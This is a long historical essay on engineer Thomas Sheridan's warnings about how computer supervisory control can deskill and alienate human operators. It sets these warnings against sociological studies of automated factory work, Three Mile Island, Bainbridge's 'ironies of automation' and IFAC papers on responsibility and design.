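# Thomas Sheridan's warnings about alienation and the social effects of computer control

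## Supervisory control and the debate about automated work before 1980

Thomas B. Sheridan (born 1929) is an American engineer who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He taught mechanical engineering and applied psychology there, and worked on the control of aircraft, trains, process plants and robots for space and the deep sea. He did much to define supervisory control, in which a person plans a task, instructs a computer to carry it out, monitors the computer and sometimes overrides it. Beginning with a 1980 essay, he also warned that supervisory control could alienate the people who do it. He thought they might lose their skills, stop understanding the machine, feel remote from the results and give up responsibility for them.

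Sociologists had been looking for alienation in factories for about twenty years when Sheridan began writing about it, and they disagreed about whether automation reduced or increased it. Much of the disagreement depends on which parts of a supervisor's job a worker is given.

### The supervisor's job

Sheridan wrote *Automation*, a short paper, for fellow specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together. The paper divides supervision into six functions: planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring what it does, diagnosing problems, intervening when necessary, and learning from experience.

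An operator in a chemical plant might have to keep a reactor at the right temperature. Under manual control, the operator reads a gauge, judges whether the temperature is drifting, turns a steam valve a little and reads the gauge again. Engineers say the person closes the loop, because what they see guides what they do, and what they do changes what they see next. Under computer control, a sensor, a program and a motorized valve close the loop instead. The operator now works out what temperature the next batch needs and within what limits (planning), enters those values (programming), and watches the displays while the computer holds them (monitoring). When a reading goes wrong, the operator must find out whether the fault lies in the reactor, the sensor or the program (diagnosing), and then perhaps take over the valve or shut the reactor down (intervening). The operator uses what they learned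 from the episode to plan the next batch (learning).

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) gave a five-step version, without a separate step for diagnosis, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop that Sheridan chaired for the US National Research Council. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments in a quick inner loop, intervenes and gives new instructions in a slower one, and applies what has been learned to planning only at long intervals. The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with the boss of a human staff, who gives general directives, leaves the staff to turn them into detailed actions, and gets back summaries. Strictly, it covers only computers that act on fresh information between instructions, but a looser sense includes computers that merely translate commands or condense data for display. Sheridan and Hennessy noted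 that the supervisor may not know which kind is at work, because he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

Their examples include a lift operator who overrides an automatic system by pressing the "door open" button for a late passenger. In a nuclear power station, the main emergency safeguards start automatically in an extreme fault, but the operators must take the follow-up actions and handle milder failures entirely themselves. Operators remained in such plants partly because engineers could not write down the equations, or even the criteria of success, for unusual situations.

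An operator who performs all six functions has a fairly full job, but real jobs can include fewer of them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation can leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks": checking that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, calling someone more experienced or taking over. In such a plant, someone else, probably an engineer in an office, does the planning and programming. The sociologists were, in effect, arguing about whether automation tends to produce the fuller job or the more limited one.

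### Alienation as a position and as a feeling

Karl Marx made alienation part of arguments about work in manuscripts he wrote in 1844. Brimer (1977) sets out his reasoning in *Technology, Alienation, and the South Korean Factory Worker*. Under capitalism, a worker sells his labour as a commodity. Someone else owns the tools and the product, and he faces the product as an independent force. His relations with fellow workers suffer, and he eventually becomes a stranger to himself, because work that ought to express his powers has become a way of paying for other things. Marx wrote that he "feels himself at home only during his leisure time", and attributed this misery to the sale of labour, the division of labour and private property.

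In his 1959 article "On the Meaning of Alienation", the American sociologist Melvin Seeman distinguished five meanings of the word that a survey could measure separately. Powerlessness is the expectation that one's own actions will not determine the outcomes one cares about. Meaninglessness is being unable to tell what to believe or to predict the results of one's actions. Normlessness is the expectation that only disapproved means will work, as when promotion goes to favourites. Isolation means placing little value on the goals that one's society or organization prizes. Self-estrangement means working only for later rewards and finding none in the activity itself.

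Meaninglessness can occur without a formal lack of power. An operator may have full authority to override a computer but no idea what it will do next. Sheridan later called this state "mystification."

Many scales for measuring alienation followed. In *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, the historian Clavey counted 66 articles on alienation in the *American Sociological Review* between 1950 and 1960, and more than 275 over the next ten years. But scales based on survey answers record workers' feelings, while Marx's argument started from their position at work. A worker can have no say over the pace or purpose of a job and not mind, or have a good deal of say and still resent the limits.

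The best-known product of this research was *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), by the sociologist Robert Blauner. *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review of the book in Dissent, warned that "alienation" was coming to mean a vague malaise unconnected to the structure of society. The reviewer took an example from Blauner's own data. Textile workers who tended machines showed rather little self-estrangement, but they lived in traditional communities where nobody expected control or self-expression at work. Printers, who had a craft tradition, expected both. A low score for self-estrangement may therefore reflect either a good job or low expectations.

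### Blauner's curve and Shepard's test

Blauner had worked in factories and read the young Marx before he wrote the Berkeley dissertation that became his book. He used four forms of alienation: powerlessness, meaninglessness, isolation and self-estrangement (which Clavey calls fragmentation). He contrasted them with the freedoms of control, purpose, belonging and selfhood. He argued that, historically, alienation is low in craft work, rises as machines divide the work, peaks on the assembly line and falls again in automated plants. He wrote that a graph of this pattern would show an "inverted U-curve".

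Blauner explained the downward half by contrasting car assembly lines with continuous-process plants. On an assembly line, the division of labour cuts the work into fragments and the conveyor sets the pace. In a continuous-process plant, oil or chemicals flow through closed pipes and vessels, so nobody has to handle the product. The operators watch instruments and adjust controls, and each is responsible for a whole stretch of the process. Blauner thought this brought the process as a whole back into the worker's view.

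Jon Shepard tested the curve directly in his 1968 dissertation at Michigan State University, *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*. From a large local branch of the car workers' union, he drew random samples of men on the final assembly line and of skilled maintenance workers such as electricians, welders and pipefitters. The interviews covered 96 of the 120 eligible assemblers and 117 of the 143 craftsmen. For automated work, he tried to reach every operator, or monitor, at an oil refinery, and his analysis covers 92 of them. Each interview took about an hour.

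Shepard measured powerlessness with eight items, each on a scale from 1 to 7, covering matters such as whether a man could vary the steps of his job, leave his work area, take a short rest and change his speed. The items on meaninglessness covered how well he understood how his job fitted in with other jobs and with the organization. Shepard added up the scores and split the whole sample near the middle into "high" and "low" groups.

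| Share scoring high | Craftsmen | Assemblers | Refinery monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | 19% | 93% | 43% |
| Meaninglessness | 42% | 73% | 34% |

Both rows follow the pattern that Blauner predicted. Normlessness followed the same pattern, though more weakly, and so did Shepard's three measures of attachment to work: how far a man judged himself by his job, whether he shared the company's goals, and whether he worked only for the pay. Controlling for age, education and income one at a time did not change the pattern.

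Monitors were slightly less likely than craftsmen to be unaware of how their jobs fitted in, but more than twice as likely to score high on powerlessness. This difference between the two rows matters for supervisory control. The curve fell after its peak, but for powerlessness it ended well above where it started.

Shepard split the sample at the middle, so "high" means high compared with the other men he interviewed. The 93 percent is therefore not a measure of how many assemblers felt powerless by any outside standard, and the 43 percent would have been different if he had left the assemblers out. His craftsmen were maintenance men who repaired mass-production machinery in a modern car plant, not the artisans whom automation might replace. He used the three groups to represent three periods of history, although all of them were at work in the same years, and he did not follow anyone from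 one kind of work to another.

A larger difficulty is that the monitors worked in a different industry from the craftsmen and assemblers, who also shared a union. The upward half of the curve is therefore a fairly clean comparison, but the downward half may also reflect differences between the industries. Shepard knew this and described the differences, but did not test their effects. In a 1947 survey, 29 percent of car workers expected a layoff within six months, against 2 percent of oil and chemical workers. Over half of car workers were in plants with more than 2,500 employees, while the refinery had two units with roughly 200 production workers each. The refinery's founder had also refused to allow organization charts. Oil refining had $110,000 of capital per production worker, compared with $15,000 in manufacturing as a whole, so a refinery had good reason to keep its few operators content.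 Any of these differences could make a refinery worker feel less powerless, whether or not he supervised an automatic process.

Brimer took Shepard's questions to an assembly plant and an oil refinery in Seoul between 1975 and 1977. Alienation was again highest in assembly-line work and much lower in craft and automated work, although some of the hypotheses failed. The pattern had now held in a second country, but nobody had tested it in a different automated industry, since the automated plant was again a refinery.

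### Braverman: who does the planning?

Harry Braverman, who had been a coppersmith, a pipefitter and a steelworker before going into publishing, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that the whole line of research had asked the wrong question. In his view, managers had been separating the conception of work from its execution since the late nineteenth century. Planning moved to an office and workers carried out instructions, which made them cheaper to hire and easier to control. He saw automation as a continuation of this process.

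Sheridan started with Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor wanted all possible "brain work" moved from the shop to a planning department. Over 26 years of metal-cutting experiments, he recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests of twelve variables, such as the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool. The tests led to a special slide rule that gave the best settings for a job. Machinists who had relied on their own judgment now had to follow the instructions.

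Braverman argued that numerical control completed what Taylor had begun. A numerically controlled machine tool cuts metal by following coded instructions, at that time usually on punched paper tape. The machinist's job was divided among a programmer in an office, who turned the drawing into a list of movements, a typist, who punched the tape, and an operator, who loaded the machine and watched it. Braverman saw no technical need for this split, since machinists already knew most of what a programmer had to know. As evidence that operators' work had lost skill, he quoted a reply to a University of Michigan survey, which estimated that training a conventional operator cost about twelve times as much as training one for numerical control. He converted this ratio into four years of training against four months. The reply was a manager's estimate of training costs, and is weak evidence of what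 operators turned out to need once the machines were running.

He had better support from James Bright of the Harvard Business School, who had no quarrel with management. Bright had studied thirteen highly automated plants in the 1950s, among them an engine factory, a bakery and a refinery. He ranked machinery on seventeen levels, from the bare hand to equipment that corrects its own actions. Bright concluded that the skill a job demands rises through the first four levels, then declines, and drops steeply once the machine adjusts itself. Even maintenance changed less than people assumed. In one crew of 700, the plant engineer needed only three or four men per shift who could repair electronics. Bright advised employers to stop demanding qualifications that the work did not require. He drew his curve by eye to summarize what he judged to be typical, but he had looked for higher skill and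 was surprised not to find it.

Sociologists call this loss of skill deskilling. It can happen because a person stops practising a skill or, as Braverman had in mind, because someone redesigns the job to require less of it.

Braverman then challenged Blauner's best case, the chemical operator. Blauner had admitted that these men did not need to understand the chemistry, and one refinery executive had told him that they were "only watchmen". In 1971 the best-paid grade of chemical operator earned less on average than the worst-paid grade of maintenance mechanic. Braverman asked why the job paid so little if it really gave a worker command of the entire process. He argued that people who admired the job had mistaken clean work and dials for knowledge.

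One piece of Braverman's evidence counts against his argument. He quoted an operator who was furious that his supervisor thought chimpanzees could do the job, and who said that "it takes skill to be an operator". The British researcher Joan Woodward had similarly argued that plant operators have to take in a great deal of information and act on it continuously, which the usual grading of manual skill does not account for. Braverman dismissed her explanation, but the skill she described is close to what Sheridan would call monitoring and diagnosing, and neither pay grades nor months of training measure it well.

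Braverman also refused, on principle, to study what workers thought. He had a fair point about questionnaires. When pollsters offered Americans a choice of upper, middle and lower class, as many as 90 percent picked the middle, but when one researcher added "working class" to the list, that became the majority answer. He thought surveys of job satisfaction were no better, since they measured how far people had adjusted to degraded work. Blauner had nearly conceded this when he wrote that the typical industrial worker was "probably satisfied and self-estranged". But because Braverman ignored workers' views, he had no explanation for why the same job could strike two people differently, or why Shepard's monitors so seldom gave the same answers as the men on the line.

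### The machine tools

In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble (1979) examined the origins of numerical control, Braverman's main example. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to automate machine tools. One was record-playback, which General Electric and a smaller firm, Gisholt, developed in 1946 and 1947. The machinist still created the program, by making the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on magnetic tape. The tape could then reproduce the part any number of times.

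Unlike record-playback, numerical control did not need a machinist to perform the job first. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and brought in an MIT laboratory, which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. The program was now calculated from the engineering drawing, before long with the help of a large computer. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology and had paid to buy and install over 100 machines in its contractors' factories. Record-playback never properly reached the market.

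Noble found that managers' desire for control was part of the reason. One visitor to a demonstration of record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A General Electric engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, while numerical control shifted that control to management. At a plant in Connecticut, Noble asked two managers why operators did not write their own simple programs. They raised technical objections, which he answered one by one, until one of them confided that the company did not want operators to write programs.

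These recollections and remarks come from a limited number of interviews, and Noble did not rely on them alone. The Air Force needed aircraft parts so intricate that neither hand methods nor record-playback could produce them. Numerical control was also expected to save on templates and fixtures, and the subsidy attracted firms regardless of how their managers felt about machinists. The desire for control was one of several reasons, and Noble stressed it because other histories had left it out.

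Someone at the machine had to notice and correct for worn tools, rough castings and programming mistakes, and a crash was very expensive. Managers had expected the tape to set the pace of work, with the operator only loading parts and pressing buttons. Many firms started with unskilled operators but soon changed their minds. Operators could also override the programmed speed with a dial, and in shop after shop Noble found the dials set at 70 or 80 percent. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble producing good parts.

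In Sheridan's terms, management had taken planning and programming away from workers but found that it still needed skilled monitoring and intervention. Noble criticized Braverman on this point, for inferring what had happened to the work from what managers had intended.

The best evidence in the dispute comes from two factories with the same types of machine. By the late 1970s machine tools had small computers attached, so an operator could edit a program at the machine. General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, allowed only supervisors and programmers to do this, and often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmers were there, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had about as many employees and made similar products, but it trained all its operators in programming. They changed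 the order of operations, added and removed steps, and sometimes restructured whole programs. A programmer there told Noble that he did not mind, because the operator knew best.

The difference came from a strong union, which had hired the government's computing centre to study the new systems and had a shop steward assigned to examine each one before it arrived. Noble called the arrangement unusual even for Norway. The comparison shows that the same kind of machine can be used in a full supervisory job or a reduced one, but not which plant got more from its machines, because Noble gave no output figures for either.

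### Which comparison gives which answer

Blauner treated technology as the main influence on how alienating a job is, so he would have had trouble explaining why jobs differed between Kongsberg and Lynn when the machines were alike. Neither he nor Shepard could say how much of the refinery monitors' better scores came from the monitoring and how much from having secure jobs in small plants. Braverman could explain Lynn, but he had more trouble explaining why some shops put their skilled men back on the automatic machines, or why monitors knew at least as much as craftsmen about where their work fitted in. He might have replied that such men had learned to expect little, as Blauner's textile workers had, but he had no evidence about what they expected.

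The two sides also judged automated work against different baselines. Among the monitors, 43 percent scored high on powerlessness, compared with 93 percent of assembly-line workers and 19 percent of craftsmen, so automated work looks like a release from the assembly line but a loss for someone used to a craft. Braverman made the comparison with craft work historically, through the machinist who used to plan the cut as well as make it. But the loss applies only to control over the work. The monitors did slightly better than the craftsmen on knowing how their job fit into the whole, so a person who moved from a craft to monitoring could understand more of the operation while controlling less of the work.

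No one in this debate had followed a group of workers as they moved from manual work to screens, as Shoshana Zuboff would in the 1980s. Sheridan studied pilots, people who worked with robots, and process operators, including the refinery and chemical workers Blauner and Braverman had disagreed about. Few of them had come from an assembly line. They or their predecessors had controlled the aircraft or the process by hand, so the relevant comparison for them is with craft work.

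## Sheridan's first warnings, 1980 to 1987

Sheridan described his worries to general readers in October 1980 in "Computer Control and Human Alienation", an essay in the magazine *Technology Review*. Eighteen months earlier, operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had misread their instruments while a reactor lost cooling. The accident gave engineers a pressing reason to ask what happens to people who supervise automatic systems.

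### Three Mile Island and the 1980 essay

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Maintenance work had disabled several indicators on the main control panel. According to Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?*, the federal regulator required these to be marked with cardboard tags, which also covered other parts of the panel. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the MIT engineer Mary Cummings counts the way information was presented among the main causes of the accident. The controllers had more information than they could put together, and some of it was misleading.

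Sheridan sat on a National Research Council committee that drew a similar lesson. Its report, *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), cites Three Mile Island as an example of the disasters that can follow when operators have a wrong mental picture of the system. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of his field up to 1985, Sheridan (2020) remarks that the nuclear industry "suddenly 'discovered' human factors" after the accident. In Seeman's terms, the operators' trouble was closer to meaninglessness than to powerlessness, because they could act on the plant but could not tell what it was doing.

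In *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, Sheridan (2014) summarized the argument of the 1980 essay. Users often do not understand how automation works or why it does what it does, so they do not quite trust it. Yet they also see that it can do marvellous things, and sometimes they expect it to know more than it does. These expectations get them into trouble, especially when something unusual happens.

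The same people can trust a machine both too little and too much if they don't know its limits. An operator who knew that a controller was reliable in steady running but poor during start-up could rely on it in the first case and watch it closely in the second. An operator without that knowledge has only a general impression to go on, which will sometimes make the controller seem more reliable than it is and sometimes less.

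Sheridan connected this with *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener likened computers to the Golem, an artificial creature of Jewish legend, because they do what someone has programmed them to do, which may differ from what their users want and expect.

Sheridan illustrated his point with the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft lost height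 and then speed. The crew tried to climb away at 100 feet, but the landing gear and rear fuselage struck the sea wall. The accident report attributed the crash to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan agreed that more training was one answer, but also asked whether some systems have too many modes for a busy crew to keep track of.

Sheridan wrote his summary 34 years after the essay, in an article about aviation, and what he learned in between may have shaped some of its emphasis. The National Research Council report is much closer in time to the essay, since its committee first met two months after the essay appeared. In the report's chapter on supervisory control, Sheridan, Baruch Fischhoff, Michael Posner and Richard Pew explain in more detail how a competent person can lose track of an automatic system.

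It begins with jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Failures come without notice, and the operator may have only seconds or minutes to act. A wrong decision can have very serious consequences. A person who has been out of the control loop needs time to catch up with the state of the process, and may first have to work out how to get the right information from the computer. A recent count at one large new nuclear plant found that a loss of coolant could set off 500 alarms within a minute and 800 more during the next. The operator was supposed to infer the fault from the pattern of alarms.

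The chapter also points out that a system's designers and operators may have different mental models of it, meaning different ideas of its parts and how they affect one another. Operators who don't realize this get unpleasant surprises, while those who do may avoid the system's more advanced functions for fear of what will happen in unfamiliar territory. Sheridan's summary of his essay similarly pairs too much trust with too little, but the chapter explains the cause. It suggests involving operators in the design, or at least showing them how it developed, and providing displays that show what the computer "knows" and assumes, and what it will do next.

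These were proposals for research. The National Research Council chapter acknowledges that there were no good principles for designing a supervisor's job and no agreed way to measure mental workload. Three Mile Island had shown that operators could misunderstand a plant at a critical moment, but it provided no evidence of how often supervisors felt estranged from their work on an ordinary day.

### The Kyoto paper and the question of blame

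In 1981 Sheridan addressed fellow control engineers at the Kyoto congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). He gave a plenary paper, "Adapting automation to man, culture and society", with Tibor Vámos of Hungary and Shuhei Aida of Japan. The journal *Automatica* printed it in November 1983.

Part of the paper dealt with how far automation should go. Sheridan and his co-authors arranged the help that a computer might give a supervisor on a scale of "degrees of assistance", according to Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*. Such a scale gives engineers options between a manual system and an automatic one.

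The paper also discussed employment and the content of work. Černetič, Strmčnik and Brandt (2002), in *Revisiting the Social Impact of Automation*, cite it for the points that automation redistributes jobs, creating some as it removes others, and that changes in what people do at work and how they do it alienate them from that work. Braverman had already made the point about alienation, but he blamed managers who wanted cheaper and more obedient labour, while the three engineers were addressing the people who designed the machines.

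Their remark about responsibility has lasted longest. In her argument about weapons and medical systems, Cummings quotes their statement that people using a computer "may feel that the machine is in complete control, disclaiming personal accountability" for errors or poor performance. In this account, the user first comes to feel that the machine is running things, and then declines to answer for the result. That feeling depends on how the arrangement looks to the user, which may differ from how control is actually divided. A supervisor with a working override switch could still feel this way after months without needing it.

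A person who disclaims an outcome is still accountable for it, in the sense that an employer or a court can demand an explanation. If Sheridan and his co-authors were right, the danger was that an organization would rely on a named person to take care over an outcome that the person no longer regarded as theirs.

They wrote only that users "may" feel this, and Sheridan did not treat the matter as settled. The National Research Council chapter, published ten months before the Kyoto paper appeared in print, lists among its unanswered questions what gives operators a feeling of control and how they assign responsibility for successes and failures.

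According to the same chapter, it can be hard to tell when an operator who blames the computer is evading responsibility, because operators and computers exchange information in complicated ways and the error, "if there ever was any", might lie in the hardware, the software design, the maintenance or the management. The usual rule that people should have ultimate authority over machines did not help much, because engineers were ill prepared to say who should have authority in which circumstances, and for how long. Investigators need people to speak openly about what happened, but people are less open when the same investigators are looking for someone to blame. Anyone who later reads an inquiry's report will also tend to exaggerate what the operator could have foreseen.

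By 1987 Sheridan was writing about this with more confidence. Černetič and colleagues report that he saw lines of responsibility as often blurred, and that he thought some workers wrongly blamed the control system or the computer. Judging that they were wrong requires knowing where the blame belongs, which is sometimes easy, as when a supervisor ignores a clear warning. But in a case like Three Mile Island, where the panel was confusing, blaming the machine could be both an excuse and an accurate report.

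Others in the robot business had similar concerns. The American robot manufacturer Joseph Engelberger said in 1981 that making "a robot of a man" would always be far easier than making a robot like a man. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, slides from a supervisory control course, quotes the line beside a list of problems that includes deskilling and loss of accountability.

The Kyoto paper came out when interest in the social impact of automation was at its height. Černetič and colleagues searched three citation databases for publications on the subject and found 24 from 1976 to 1980, 60 from 1981 to 1985 and 38 from 1986 to 1990. The databases were growing too, but the subject's share of all publications on automation also rose and fell, from 3.4 percent to 4.9 and back to 3.5. Mårtensson and Černetič (2002), in *IFAC 2002 Milestone Report for the area "Social Impact of Automation"*,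 singled out two papers as historic milestones in the field, the Kyoto paper and the 1991 paper by Martin and colleagues.

### Bainbridge's argument from performance

The issue of *Automatica* that carried the Kyoto paper also contained *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page article by Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London (Bainbridge, 1983). She wrote mainly about process plants and asked whether the operator left in the control room could do what the designers expected. She concluded that the usual way of automating a plant made the operator's remaining work harder, and some of it impossible.

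Her case starts with manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make very few adjustments and the output goes smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like a beginner. If he takes over and the output starts to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his action. He will usually be taking over because something has gone wrong, when he needs more than ordinary skill.

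Knowledge fades as well, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. They develop it by acting on a process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

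These difficulties remain even if the operator only watches and calls for help when necessary. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

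Her sharpest point is that operators cannot fully check a computer that designers installed because it can take more factors into account, more quickly, than a person can. Operators cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the designers chose the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

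Bainbridge's argument comes closest to Sheridan's here. Both thought that operators who cannot follow what the computer is doing are in a bad position, and both wanted designers to make its workings easier to follow. Bainbridge wrote that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even where others would be technically more efficient.

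Bainbridge also gave about half a page to how operators feel. A job reduced to monitoring is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it offers no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires. Skill is a large part of a worker's status, inside and outside the plant. Deskilled workers may insist on high pay because it is the last sign of a status that the job no longer supports. Braverman had treated low pay as evidence that chemical operators were not really skilled, but on her account pay can lag behind changes in the work and is an even less reliable guide to skill than he supposed.

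The little evidence she gives on attitudes does not all support Sheridan. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators took back control whenever they could instead of leaving responsibility to the machine. This suggests that people who dislike supervising a computer may interfere with it rather than withdraw, although it is a single anecdote from an unnamed plant, and the operators may have wanted practice or relief from boredom.

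She also cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), which compared the features of control systems with operators' reports of their health and sense of achievement. Operators of highly controllable processes reported less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatic equipment. Operators also reported a stronger sense of achievement when the process was controllable, the interface well designed and the work varied. These correlations cannot establish causes, but they suggest that automation need not harm operators if the process remains controllable and the work varied. This fits the contrast Noble had found between Lynn and Kongsberg.

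Sheridan and Bainbridge differed over what counts as a failure. Bainbridge was concerned about operators' boredom and low morale partly because stress leads to errors and dissatisfaction leads to costly absences. Sheridan considered it a harm in itself if people did not understand their work or feel that its results were theirs, so a plant could fail by his standard even if it ran for thirty years without an accident.

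The difference affects the remedies. Bainbridge recommends that a plant shut itself down automatically if shutdown is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thinks a reliable automatic response is essential, and that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. These measures protect the plant by taking tasks away from operators, so they could leave operators with even less reason to feel in control. Other proposals would both protect the plant and help operators feel in control. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea is "laughable", giving them practice on a simulator. She adds that, ironically, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

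### Twenty experts in Budapest

Members of IFAC also disagreed over what automation should achieve. Its committee on the social effects of automation was founded in 1971, and a separate working group on man-machine systems studied controls, displays and human performance. The two groups had been discussing whether "humanization of technology" conflicted with "human engineering" for efficiency and productivity, or whether the two could support each other.

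At the 1984 congress in Budapest, Sheridan ran a Delphi study with twenty experts from the two groups. A Delphi study is a structured poll, usually in several rounds, in which the experts see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. Martin and colleagues report that Sheridan wanted to find out how the experts differed over creating good working conditions for operators in industry. At the next congress, in Munich in 1987, Jan Forslin, who later co-edited the papers of IFAC's first workshop on culture and automation, interpreted the results as a list of opposites. These are the main ones:

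| Topic | Man-machine systems group | Social effects group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical development | Deterministic | Interactive |
| View of the human being | Partial | Holistic |
| Organizations | Mechanistic | Organic |
| How change happens | Implementation | Participation |
| Social objectives | Control | Emancipation |
| Variation between people | Nuisance | Asset |
| Data | Quantitative | Qualitative |
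| Method | Experimental | Interpretative |
| Systems | Closed | Open |

Some of these contrasts directly affect how a control room is run. If two operators run the same unit differently, an engineer who sees variation as a nuisance will look for a design that makes them work the same way, while one who sees it as an asset will want to know whether either has found a better method. An engineer who thinks of change as implementation brings a finished system to the plant, but one who thinks of it as participation gives the operators a say while the designers can still alter the system.

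Forslin thought the whole list reflected a psychological difference between the man-machine specialists, who needed control, and the social effects specialists, who needed less of it. This is his least secure conclusion, because a poll about working conditions does not measure personality. The two groups had also chosen different careers and learned different methods, which could account for much of the pattern.

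There is little evidence for even the plainer contrasts. Twenty people, all active in one engineering federation, cannot represent everyone who designs or studies automated work. Martin and colleagues don't report how many people in each group held each view, so we can't tell whether the groups differed sharply or overlapped heavily. A table of opposites also leaves out people in the middle, such as Sheridan, who had made his name with quantitative models of human operators but was now writing about alienation. Discussion at the Munich congress suggested that others also combined the two approaches, and that more were managing to do so as the field matured.

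### What the 1991 plenary kept, added and demanded

Five engineers took up the subject again in a plenary paper at IFAC's 1990 congress in Tallinn, and *Automatica* published the paper the following year. They were Martin, of the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe; Kivinen, of the Finnish oil company Neste; Rijnsdorp, who taught at a Dutch university; Rodd, who taught at a Welsh one; and Rouse, of the American firm Search Technology.

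Martin and colleagues began from the Kyoto paper and kept its concern about responsibility. They feared that in large, complex systems people would come to believe "the system's in charge". If that happened, they wrote, nobody would be in charge. They also linked this to the loss of skill, arguing that turning workers into mere machine operators destroys their willingness and ability to act responsibly.

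They then explained what a person needs in order to carry responsibility, which the remark about disclaiming accountability had not done. The person must have the knowledge and skill to interpret the situation and act on it, and the authority and freedom to decide. Under the usual kind of automation that Bainbridge described, an operator gradually loses the knowledge. At the General Electric plant in Lynn, where managers locked the controls, operators lacked the authority. In either situation, "it wasn't up to me" may be a fair description of the job, and urging the operator to feel more responsible would not change that.

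Their best example comes from oil refining, where companies had tried to use computers to find the most profitable combination of settings. Operators thought about limits one at a time. They knew, for instance, that a certain temperature must never go above 435 degrees, because coke would build up in the equipment. The computer would recommend 439 degrees, along with a 0.7 percent increase in one flow, a small cut in one pressure and several other changes, without showing how these made the higher temperature safe. Operators could not follow the reasoning and would still have to answer for any upset, so they tended to play safe and ignore the computer.

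This is nearly the reverse of what the Kyoto paper had warned about. The operators were just as mystified, but they kept responsibility and rejected the computer's help, probably because it was only advising them and they knew they would get the blame. So failing to understand a machine does not by itself make people surrender responsibility to it. They may do so where the machine acts without them or where nobody holds them to account, and may reject its advice where they expect to be blamed for its mistakes. Martin and colleagues recommended simpler, decentralized calculations, somewhat short of the mathematical optimum, that operators could supervise for themselves.

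They also described the design of a major refinery extension, which would double the number of processing units. The units shared their energy supplies, so a disturbance in one could quickly spread to the rest, and the operators would have to cooperate closely. The designers chose 13-inch screens instead of the more fashionable 19-inch ones so that even two short operators could see each other over the consoles while seated. Changing the organization was harder. The operators had worked in two teams with separate supervisors, which blocked communication, and bringing them together took common training and supervision. These changes addressed whether operators still deal with one another, which neither Bainbridge's argument nor the remark about accountability had covered.

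Their most striking figures come from a factory in Nordenham, Germany, where the firm Felten & Guilleaume employed 567 people making electrical switchgear and motors. In one part of the mechanical workshop, managers gave a group of workers responsibility for setting up the machines, making the parts, keeping stock, doing routine maintenance, inspecting quality and planning their own work up to a week ahead. In Sheridan's terms, the workers were planning again as well as monitoring. After eighteen months, work passed through the shop in half the time, output per person had risen by 25 percent and the workers were proud of their work. However, there was no similar workshop for comparison, and so many things changed at once that nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the workers' new authority and how much from better organized production.

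The paper is weaker on culture, which its authors thought engineers had neglected. They sensibly asked whether a technology designed in one country suits another, but answered with broad generalizations about African and Japanese attitudes to service, based partly on visitors' observations in Tokyo hotels and railway stations. They did acknowledge that they were writing as technologists, not sociologists.

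From this they drew a philosophy of design, "people are in charge". They held that a system's purpose is to support the people in it as they pursue the objectives they are responsible for. Designers should therefore help people overcome their limitations and extend their abilities, and make sure that users will accept the result. Designers should also study users and their work before settling on a product, and plan from the start how to test whether it solves the users' problem. They did not consider whether people ought to be in charge a technical question. But they left open how a designer could ensure that people go on feeling responsible, which was the difficulty Sheridan had raised.

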